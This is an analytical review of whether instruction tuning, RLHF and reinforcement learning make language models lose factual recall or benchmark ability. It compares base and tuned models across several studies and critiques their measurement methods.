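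None of their main tasks tests factual recall. Mathematics, translation and following instructions all rely on general skills, and a short prompt can bring out a skill that applies to thousands of questions. Each fact, however, must either be in the weights already or be supplied separately. Suppose a model gives the correct area of each of 10,000 lakes a probability of 1 in 1,000. A program that supplied the missing answers would need about 10 bits per lake, or 100,000 bits in total. If a 4,000-bit program raised the model's score across all 10,000 lakes, most of the areas must have been in the weights.

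The same test could compare a base model with its tuned version. If the shortest known program for a given level of recall were much longer for the tuned model, tuning would have made the facts harder to access. If a short program restored the lost recall, the facts would still be in the model. This experiment would test factual knowledge more directly than the GSM8K results do.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

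Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards only the model's own attempts. An attempt the model never makes can't earn a reward, so one might expect this training to strengthen only what the model can already do.

Researchers test whether fine-tuning teaches more than format by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged or lower at large k, they call the effect sharpening, because the model more reliably produces solutions it could already find. If both rise, they call it expansion.

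Much of the evidence points to sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In a tiny experiment, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell by 3.4, though differences that small could be chance. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models. Much of the gain came from finishing before the token limit or from making fewer mistakes on problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. Solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5%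 held up.

But all 20 of Yang's starting models had already learned to write long reasoning, so they were not strictly base models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning followed the usual pattern of raising pass@1 and slightly lowering pass@32. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, which left reinforcement learning little to do except refine them.

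The result has limits. Gains were weaker on harder competition problems until the team added 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining, and some runs on the earliest checkpoints produced no improvement. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and the pretraining mix contained more mathematics than usual.

For long problems, whether training seems to teach a new ability or sharpen an existing one may depend mainly on how many attempts the base model gets. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves a model at sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it build longer solutions that the base model lacked. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time, independently. It succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so 32 attempts have only a 3% chance of including a success. If training raises each step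 to 90%, a single attempt succeeds 35% of the time. In a test with 32 attempts, this looks like a new ability. With 5,000 attempts, the base model would have a 99% chance of at least one success, and the same training would look like sharpening.

Recalling a fact usually involves no such steps to improve. If a model never produces the correct area of a lake, practice can't teach it the number. Reinforcement learning can probably only raise the probability of correct answers that the model already sometimes gives.

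In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model, Qwen3-4B, write solutions to 120 competition problems, and replaced its token with that of its trained version only where the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of positions and raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. Lin and colleagues found a similarly small share of shifted tokens between base and chat models, but Zhang and colleagues replaced the tokens and measured the effect. Their fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later replacements, and choosing those replacements required running the trained model at every step.

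Bansal and colleagues also tested how mathematics training affected scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores by 4 to 8 points on average, whether the training data had one solution per problem or about 23. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left them almost unchanged.

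## Do average benchmark scores fall after instruction tuning and RLHF?

Ouyang and colleagues had seen fine-tuning lower scores on tests unrelated to the training in 2022, before Bansal and colleagues did. They found that RLHF had made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, where the model answers questions about a passage; HellaSwag, where it chooses the ending that fits the description of an everyday event; and a French-to-English translation test. They called such losses an "alignment tax" and worried that large losses would push people towards more capable models without alignment training.

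Their remedy was to mix some pretraining back into the reinforcement learning stage, which then maximised:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(t)]

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and t is a piece of ordinary pretraining text. The β term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, and the γ term rewards it for still predicting web pages and books well. With the γ term, the drops in score shrank on all four benchmarks, and labelers liked the answers just as much. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on the other three. Raising β instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

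None of the four benchmarks depends much on stored facts. SQuAD and DROP supply the facts in the passage, and translation needs vocabulary more than knowledge of the world. Some of the loss may also come from answer style. SQuAD and DROP use F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the reference is "1889" and the model writes "It opened in 1889", those shares are 1/4 and 1, and the F1 score is 0.4, whereas "1889" alone would score 1. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences can therefore lose points even if it reads the passage just as well.

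### GPT-4 on exams

OpenAI tested knowledge more directly by giving the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4 before and after post-training. The average score was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the post-trained model. Scores on individual exams changed far more than the average did.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
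| AMC 12 (competition mathematics) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| AP Art History | 80 | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |

After tuning, scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Most of the large changes come from short exams, where a few questions make a big difference. The 13-point fall in microeconomics comes from four questions, and the 12-point rise on the AMC 12 comes from three. The changes don't split clearly between exams that test recall and those that test reasoning. The tuned model did worse on medicine and art history, but better on all three sommelier exams, which are mostly recall.

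The average gives a 25-question exam the same weight as one with 1,080 questions, but weighting every question equally makes little difference. By that count, GPT-4 gave about seven fewer right answers after RLHF, out of some 3,300 questions. But this net change includes about 34 fewer right answers on the medical exam, by far the longest, and 23 more on the sommelier exams.

The exam prompts suited a base model well because OpenAI laid them out as an answer key, with several solved problems and an explanation before each answer. GPT-4 then wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI did not publish the same comparison for free-response questions, which it had given to the model as plain requests. It acknowledged that this method probably favours a model that can follow instructions.

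### GPT-4 on medicine

A separate evaluation also found a loss on the medical exam. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, a paper from Microsoft and OpenAI, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) compared the released GPT-4 with its base model on practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and on several public sets of medical questions. They reported a 3 to 5% advantage for the base model. Across 18 sets of questions, each tried with and without solved examples, the base model was ahead in 34 of 36 comparisons, tied in one and behind in one.

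The prompt ended with "Answer:" and an open bracket, and the researchers raised the probabilities of the option letters so much that the model could only return one of them. Refusals and long-winded replies therefore can't explain the lower scores. On the American medical questions with four options, the base model scored 86.1% and the released model 81.4% when both had five examples. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Under that simple assumption, the model would have known 81% of the answers before tuning and 75% after, so the loss of knowledge could be somewhat larger than the drop in score.

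The size of the gap depended on the prompt. On the USMLE material, the base model led by an average of 4.1 points when the prompt had no examples and by 1.5 points when it had five. The examples probably helped the released model adjust to giving bare letters, since it had learned to answer in conversation. The base model had never learned to follow requests, but forcing it to answer with a letter had already solved its formatting problem. On the other question sets, the gap shrank only from 3.5 to 3.0 points, so at least part of the loss seems to be real.

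Nori and colleagues' results fit fairly well with OpenAI's, though they appear to contradict them. OpenAI's average covered subjects from calculus to wine, and its one medical exam showed a loss of 3.2 points. We can't tell from either comparison which stage of post-training caused the loss.

### Averaging the weights

Open models let researchers study one training stage at a time. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the token-shift analysis, first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter base model, on conversations. They then trained it to give helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the answers that a reward model scored highest.

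As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first, then fell. The researchers tried several known remedies, including stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights and allowing only a small set of weights to change. All of them reduced the drop in scores, but they also reduced the reward.

The remedy with the best trade-off was nearly the simplest. Lin and colleagues took the model before RLHF and the model after it, and averaged each pair of corresponding weights:

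averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

With α = 0.2, each weight in the combined model is four-fifths its value before RLHF plus one-fifth its value after, so a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.52. The paper recommends this setting, which reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward in its tests. This suggests that much of the benefit of RLHF comes from the first small part of the change in weights.

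Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified theory in which a model relies on many cues, each of which sometimes fails. Two models trained for different purposes may rely on partly different cues, and their average can use both sets, which are less likely to fail at the same time. This works only where the two purposes have something in common. Lin and colleagues expected such overlap mainly in the early layers, which represent basic features of words. When they averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers, the reward and the benchmark scores both improved.

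Lin and colleagues then gave three blocks of layers separate values of α and applied the method to Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss in benchmark scores remains.

They also tested a version of Ouyang and colleagues' remedy. Even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, it did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suspect the sample of replayed text was too small, since it covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

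All of these losses are measured from the fine-tuned model, so they leave out any ability the model had already lost during the earlier fine-tuning on conversations. That matters because in Bansal and colleagues' mathematics runs, nearly all of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

### Choosing the preference data

More recent work looks for the cause of the tax in the training data. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, published in August, used direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. They looked for properties of a pair that predict how much damage it does, and settled on three:

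- The margin is the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the preferred answer, minus the same average for the rejected one. A large positive margin means that the model already favours the right answer and has little to learn from the pair. A large negative one means that training has to overturn a strong tendency, which takes large changes to the weights.
- The length difference is the number of tokens in the preferred answer minus the number in the rejected one. When it is large, the training signal depends more on length than on quality.
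- The similarity measures how much vocabulary the pair shares with general benchmark data. Kim and colleagues expected pairs with unusual vocabulary to interfere less with existing abilities.

To test these properties, they sorted the preference pairs by each one, split them into five equal groups and trained a separate model on each group. The model trained on the fifth with the smallest weighted margins (positive margins counted more heavily) lost 0.08 points of general ability, and the model trained on the fifth with the largest lost 3.48. Length differences gave a similar but weaker pattern. Similarity did not predict the loss of ability, but it did predict how much the model learned about preferences.

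The method combines the three properties into one risk score and trains on the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. The table shows the results of training for harmlessness. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics and instruction following. Preference accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability.

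| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, general ability | Llama 3.1 8B, preference accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 45.3 | 81.5 |
| All | 71.4 | 53.9 | 80.0 |
| A random 5% | 75.8 | 52.3 | 80.8 |
| The selected 5% | 75.9 | 56.1 | 81.4 |

For Llama, most of the improvement comes from using less data. A random 5% of the pairs gave four-fifths of the gain in preference accuracy with a fifth of the loss in general ability. Careful selection improved general ability by only another 0.15 points, but it raised preference accuracy by almost four more points. For Qwen, selection reduced the loss in general ability from 0.70 to 0.13 points. These differences are small, and the researchers tuned their method's settings on a held-out part of the same benchmarks, which may have made the results look better than they are.

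The starting models were Llama and Qwen versions that their developers had already instruction-tuned, so the first row is not a base model's score, and the table shows only the effect of a further round of preference training. Kim and colleagues assume, without testing it, that models consolidate most of their general abilities during supervised fine-tuning, which is almost the opposite of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

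### A base model with twenty attempts

The largest reported advantages for base models come from *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. The benchmarks included MedCalc, which has about 1,000 clinical calculations of 55 types, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. The table gives some of the scores, with the base model's first.

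| Model | MedCalc, no examples | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1 / 56.8 | 97.7 / 67.9 | 93.0 / 96.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7 / 44.9 | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.0 / 65.8 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 76.2 / 70.1 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 |

Without examples, the base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs on MedCalc and in seven on GSM8K, where the gap was often about 30 points. Eight examples almost closed the GSM8K gap, so the tuned models evidently could still do simple arithmetic reasoning. It is also hard to believe that a model as large as Kimi K2 can solve only two-thirds of the GSM8K problems, since GPT-4 solved 92% of them in 2023 when OpenAI gave it five examples.

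The measure explains much of this. Munjal and colleagues report Pass@20, which normally means pass@k with 20 attempts. Base and instruction-tuned models both had 20 attempts, but the attempts were very different.

| | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| How the attempts differ | Each begins with a different one of the most probable first tokens, then always takes the top token | All are ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05 |
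| Required format | None | JSON, a structured data format, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer |
| Who finds the answer | A small language model reads the text and extracts the first answer | Software reads the answer field and repairs broken JSON |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.05, that power is 20, so a token that is normally twice as likely as another becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. The tuned model's 20 attempts were therefore often nearly identical.

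Suppose a base model and its tuned version each solve a problem 20% of the time in ordinary sampling. If the base model makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%. The tuned model will repeat its most probable solution, and if that one is wrong, all 20 attempts fail. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows how a large gap can appear between two equally able models. Munjal and colleagues used the stronger sampling method for the base models to see whether it could make up for the lack of tuning, and left the same test on tuned models to future work.

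Their results are therefore good evidence that large base models can solve these problems when they have enough varied attempts, but poor evidence that tuning made the models worse. The data may also contain copying errors. Two different base models, SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, have identical MedCalc scores in six of the seven categories, and their base and tuned pairs have the widest gaps of the eight in the MedCalc test above.

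Some results in the same paper favour tuning. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, tuning raised Llama 3 3B from 29.0% to 67.2% and SmolLM 3B from 72.0% to 86.2%. For larger models, the difference depended on which software marked the answers. The base version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version with one marker and 0.8 points higher with another. Munjal and colleagues found that one of the markers rejected a correct fraction because the model had used a slightly different typesetting command.

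### Why the comparisons disagree

The prompt is the hardest thing to hold constant when comparing a base model with its tuned version. An identical prompt will not match the training format of one of them, since the tuned model was trained with a chat template and the base model was not. Nori and colleagues adapted their prompt to a conversation for the released GPT-4, which seems sensible, but then the two models differ in their prompts as well as their weights. A fairer approach would be to try several formats on each model, choose the best one for each using separate questions, and then compare their benchmark scores.

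Examples in the prompt can also determine which model scores higher. Without them, a base model may not give its answer in a usable form. But if the tester solves that problem another way, as Nori and colleagues did by forcing the model to answer with a letter, a prompt with no examples favours the base model. A comparison that gives five examples to one model and none to the other mostly measures how much the examples help.

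Multiple choice can also hide a loss of open recall, and free answers need a marker who can tell a wrong fact from an awkward reply. Reading the model's probabilities avoids some of these problems. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark of population statistics drawn from ten large American datasets. One prompt asks whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana and lists "no" and "yes" as answers. For models with open weights, the paper compares the probability of each answer with the share of people who gave it in a national survey. The model never has to write a sentence, so a base model is at less of a disadvantage. Models did poorly overall. Such a test also measures knowledge that exams miss, because a model that always gives the most common answer could pass an exam on the subject without knowing the proportions.

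The word "base" covers several starting points. OpenAI and Nori et al. compared the pretrained model with the fully tuned one. Lin et al. measured only the changes after supervised fine-tuning, and Kim et al. only the changes after a finished chat model. The losses they report therefore can't simply be added together or compared. A model released as "base" may also have already trained on instructions, as the Olmo 3 base model did.

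Outside researchers can only make these comparisons when a developer gives them access to the base model, so Munjal and colleagues used only models with open weights. They complain that studies often leave base models out or test them under restrictive settings. Researchers need the base model's score to find out what a model lost in post-training, even though hardly anyone uses base models directly and the score is a poor guide to the product people use.

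Even a perfectly fair comparison of averages would not show whether GPT-4 answered the same questions correctly before and after RLHF. It could have kept its average of about 74% by losing some correct answers and gaining as many others. The exam scores suggest that this happened, since the model lost 34 correct answers in medicine and gained 23 on wine.

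## Which individual facts does a tuned model stop stating?

Counting the answers a model lost in tuning requires comparing its two versions question by question. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, did this for nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of training. They argue that an average score makes sense when test items are interchangeable, as pictures of cats are for a program that recognises cats, but not when the items are facts, because learning one American president's name does not make up for forgetting another's.

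They sort every question into one of four groups.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | Retention | Forgetting |
| Wrong before training | Backward transfer | Non-acquisition |

Forgetting, F, is the number of questions in its group divided by the number of all questions, and so is backward transfer, BT. The two are related to accuracy in a simple way:

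accuracy after − accuracy before = BT − F

An average therefore shows only the difference between what a model gained and what it lost. If F and BT are both 12%, the average doesn't change, even though the model now gives different answers to almost a quarter of the questions.

### Correcting for guesses

Most of the benchmarks in the study are multiple choice, so some of these changes come from luck. A model that guesses twice on the same question may be right the first time and wrong the second without having forgotten anything.

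Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these lucky changes. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so the number of wrong answers gives an estimate of the number of lucky ones:

lucky answers = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

If a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, the 20% it gets wrong imply that it guessed about 6.7% correctly and knew the other 73.3%.

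A question moves into the forgetting group by luck if the model guessed it correctly before training and got it wrong afterwards. Treating these two events as independent, Harmon and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

F by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The correction for backward transfer (BT) is the share of wrong answers before training multiplied by the share of lucky answers after it, which equals the correction for F. Subtracting it therefore leaves the difference between F and BT unchanged, unless one of them would become negative and is set to zero.

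Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and that 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. Chance accounts for 0.20/3 × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points, so the corrected forgetting is 8%. Harmon and colleagues use the same example but report about 6%, both in the published paper and in the version they released in 2025. Their formula doesn't give 6%, which would require a chance term of 4 points.

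The formula also probably removes too little. It multiplies the lucky guesses by the model's overall error rate after training. But a model that had to guess a question before training will often have to guess it again, so its error rate on those questions is likely to be higher. Suppose training doesn't change what the model knows, and it scores 80% both times. It guesses on 26.7% of the questions, and each of these has a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of going from right to wrong, so 5% of all questions change by luck. The formula multiplies the 6.7% that were lucky guesses by the 20% error rate and removes only 1.3 points, so it would report 3.7% forgetting even though the model had forgotten nothing.

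This is close to a worst case, because real models rarely guess blindly and often repeat the same wrong option. To mostly avoid the problem, Harmon and colleagues also tested every model at least three times with different random seeds, then computed forgetting using only the questions on which two runs agreed with each other, both before and after training. In the example above, luck would then make only about 1% of the questions look forgotten. The results correlated strongly with those from the formula, and the amounts were also similar for models trained directly from a base model. So guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the forgetting, but it could account for a few points.

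### Results by kind of question

Harmon and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and six sets of mathematics problems with free-form answers. They divided these into nearly 100 smaller tests and grouped the tests into categories, using nine of the categories to compare tuned models with base models. They gave the base models solved examples to teach them the format. They told the tuned models to reason step by step and finish with a letter, and put this instruction inside the model's chat template where it had one.

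The table shows some of the results for instruction tuning. Each cell lists corrected forgetting, then corrected backward transfer, both as percentages of all questions in the category.

| Model | Culture | Knowledge | Liberal arts | Mathematics | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.7 / 7.9 | 6.8 / 13.3 | 8.7 / 7.2 | 7.7 / 18.9 | 8.5 / 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 8.2 / 11.0 |
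| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.0 / 5.3 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 6.2 / 17.8 | 8.0 / 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 / 3.9 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 7.6 / 9.8 | 7.3 / 19.3 | 10.8 / 11.4 |

Llama most clearly shows that average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Its estimated accuracy, corrected for guessing, was 54.5% before tuning and 55.1% after, but it stopped giving the right answer to 10.8% of the questions and started giving it to another 11.4%.

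In mathematics, the models gained far more than they lost. Part of this gain may come from the prompts. On MMLU, which supplies most of the mathematics questions, the base models had to answer immediately while the tuned models reasoned first, and reasoning helps much more with calculation than with remembering a date. Harmon and colleagues think the gains likely reflect better elicitation of what the models had already learned.

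Culture and Knowledge show the opposite pattern, with large losses and small gains in most of the models. These losses don't necessarily mean that tuning makes models forget facts about the world, because the category names are misleading. Culture contains only two tasks, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and recommending a film similar to those in a list. Knowledge combines two MMLU subjects, global facts and a miscellaneous set, with counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The last two don't depend much on stored facts. Harmon and colleagues also grouped together tests with similar patterns of forgetting, which makes the categories look more distinct than they might otherwise.

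Most of the ordinary exam facts are in Liberal arts, which covers subjects such as history, geography and law, and in Science and technology, which includes medicine and biology. After instruction tuning, the five models lost between 4% and 9% of the answers in these two categories. In Science and technology, they also gained between 9% and 15%. The losses are smaller than those in Culture and Knowledge, and I trust them more as a measure of facts that a tuned model no longer recognises.

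Larger models forgot less overall. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about one in six of the answers it knew (8.5% of all answers, out of 50.2%), while the 32-billion-parameter model lost about one in eleven (6.7% out of 72.3%). But in Culture and Knowledge, the smallest model lost the least.

### Other kinds of training

The pattern was similar when developers trained a base model directly on reasoning. QwQ-32B, which started from the same base model as the largest Qwen model in the table, forgot 5.4% of the answers and gained 10.3%. It forgot 1.1% and gained 54.8% on the free-answer mathematics problems, but forgot 15.7% in Culture. Further training on a small set of reasoning examples caused even less forgetting, 3.9% in one 32-billion-parameter model that was already instruction-tuned.

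Narrow training caused the largest losses. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a large set of mathematics solutions, stopped giving 28.8% of the right answers and gained only 4.2%. Some of these losses have little to do with facts. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes did not answer with a letter when the options were numbers, or put the right answer inside a piece of code, where the marking software did not detect it. Having another language model read the answers as well reduced the most extreme results but left the overall trends the same.

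In Harmon and colleagues' comparison, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning seemed to cause about the same amount of forgetting, although Bansal and colleagues had found that supervised fine-tuning did much more damage. Harmon and colleagues compared released models that also differ in their training data and starting points, whereas Bansal and colleagues trained the same small models both ways. The Bansal experiment is the better evidence on this point, but it only covered training on mathematics.

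Harmon and colleagues also tried to undo the forgetting by averaging the weights from before and after training, which had worked best for Lin and colleagues, but it didn't work reliably. They suspect the models being averaged were too far apart. In a Qwen model given further pretraining on code, the change in the weights was 87% as large as the original weights, and averaging it with its base model made it worse. In a reasoning model where the change was just over 20%, the averaged model often repeated the same words without giving an answer. Where the change was only 1.8%, averaging produced a small improvement. The alignment-tax experiments used models that had gone through one round of RLHF, which presumably changed the weights much less than large-scale training on code.

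### Recall without options

Multiple-choice tests can miss losses of open recall, which Khalil and Mourad tested directly. Their competition, which the workshop AKBC (2026) organised for open models with at most 32 billion parameters, asks for six kinds of fact:

- the area of a place
- the capacity of a venue
- the countries that border a country
- the stock exchanges that list a company
- the city where a person died
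- the winners of an award

For areas and capacities, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. A guess at a lake's size will seldom be that close, so luck matters much less than in a multiple-choice test with four options.

Before choosing a model, Khalil and Mourad asked four base models and their tuned versions the 100 area questions. The table gives the scores for the most frequent answer and the sampling ceilings.

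| Model | Base, completion prompt | Tuned, chat request | Tuned, completion prompt | Ceiling, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 to 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 to 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 to 0.87 |

Accuracy falls by F − BT, so the larger Gemma 3 model must have gone from right to wrong on at least 29 of the 100 questions, and the smaller one on at least 35. The true numbers are higher if tuning also corrected some answers. Khalil and Mourad report only totals, so their results don't show which lakes and islands the models got wrong after tuning. The unfamiliar format did not cause the loss, at least not in any simple way, because the tuned models did slightly worse with the base model's kind of prompt than with a chat request.

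Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo each lost 8 of 100 questions when the tuned version received a chat request. Those losses could be chance, and the models' ceilings barely changed. Gemma 2 and the larger of the Gemma 3 models come from the same company and have the same number of parameters, so the size of the loss must depend on something else. Khalil and Mourad attribute it to the particular tuning run, which seems plausible, but the two generations also differ in their pretraining.

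The ceilings are a little less informative than they look because they come from comparing the base model's completions with the tuned model's chat answers, so both the prompt and the weights differ.

### The headline gap and the gap due to the weights

For the competition, Khalil and Mourad used the base version of Gemma 3 27B and scored 0.684. Their best system for the tuned version scored 0.568. The difference of 0.116 is the main figure for the instruction tax.

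But this figure compares two systems that differ in their prompts and in how they select answers, as well as in their weights. For each question, the base model continued a few solved examples 64 to 256 times, and the software kept the answers that recurred. The tuned model received the question as a request, with six examples and, in each sample, a different hint on how to work out the answer. It then judged each proposed answer with a yes or no, and a statistical model combined these judgments with other signals to choose the final answers.

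To find the cost of the weights alone, Khalil and Mourad ran the completion system on both versions of all four models.

| Model | Gap in the area test (base against tuned, chat) | Gap in the whole competition (weights alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.350 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.290 | 0.085 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.080 | 0.000 |

For Gemma 3 27B, the weights account for about three-quarters of the headline gap. The tuned model must have scored about 0.60 with the completion system, higher than its score with the chat system that Khalil and Mourad designed for it. The abstract attributes the tax to the model's weights rather than the prompting method. That is mostly right for Gemma 3, but the weights made almost no difference for Gemma 2 or Mistral Nemo.

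A gap of 0.085 also doesn't mean that the tuned model lost 8.5% of its facts. The competition scores each question by F1, as SQuAD and DROP do, but counts whole answers instead of words. If a company trades on two exchanges and the model lists only one, it scores 0.67, because its answer is correct but only half complete. Nearly 20% of the questions have no answer, such as where a living person died, and the model scores 1 on these for returning nothing and 0 for returning a city. Some of the gap could therefore come from the tuned model being worse at leaving answers blank, rather than at recalling facts.

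The gap between the two full systems varied a lot with the kind of fact.

| Question | Tuned Gemma 3 27B, chat system | Base Gemma 3 27B, completion system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 |
| Venue capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Stock exchanges | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
| Bordering countries | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 |

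The largest gaps are for precise numbers, and the smallest is for borders, which many training documents presumably repeat. This would make sense if tuning mostly makes a model lose facts it learned only weakly, but six kinds of question are too few to establish that, and the gaps also include the effect of the different systems. The result for award questions is particularly uncertain because there were only ten.

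### How far the instruction tax generalises

Four pairs of models is a small sample, and three of the pairs are Google's. Khalil and Mourad acknowledge that they can't tell how widely the tax applies.

They were also trying to win a competition rather than run a neutral comparison. They developed the prompts and set the number of samples using the base model, then ran the tuned models through the same system. They refit the selection thresholds for the other models and put considerable effort into the alternative chat system. Still, the gap might have been smaller if they had put the same effort into a completion system for the tuned Gemma 3.

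The area test has a further bias because Khalil and Mourad tried several wordings on every model and reported the best one, choosing it on the same 100 questions they used for the score. If four wordings would each get 70% right in the long run, the best of them will score about 75% on 100 questions by luck, or somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same ones. As Khalil and Mourad point out, this helps whichever model's scores vary more between wordings. It could explain much of an 8-point gap but hardly one of 29 or 35 points. It doesn't affect the results for the whole competition, because they chose the wordings and thresholds for that system on separate training questions.

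The prompt for a tuned model can matter as much as the recall lost in tuning. In the same competition, *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) used a tuned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and scored 0.77 on area, not far below the base Gemma's 0.82. On a separate set of validation questions, the model scored 0.55 when asked directly and 0.82 when the prompt made it first distinguish a lake or island from the country around it, then recall the area, convert it to square kilometres and write down the number. Some of that gain may come from better units and formatting rather than better recall.

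Bui and colleagues tested no base model, so their result can't show whether the tuned Mistral model had lost anything. It does suggest that a tuned model's score on direct questions can badly understate what it can recall. Khalil and Mourad found less benefit from reasoning in their area test, where a version of Qwen3 tuned to reason before answering and the ordinary tuned version both got 43 of the 100 questions right. Their test doesn't show whether the tuned Gemma 3 models would have recovered their missing areas if prompted through the same steps as the Mistral model.

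## Is the missing knowledge erased or only harder to reach?

Khalil and Mourad concluded that the tuned Gemma 3 had forgotten facts it once learned, because the right answers no longer appeared in its samples. But a fact can stay in the weights even when the model stops producing the answer. If tuning only made the fact harder to reach, a tester should be able to recover it without telling the model the answer, which should be impossible if tuning erased it.

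| Test | What the tester does | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Another prompt | Asks for the same fact in a different wording, format or language | The prompt may contain hints |
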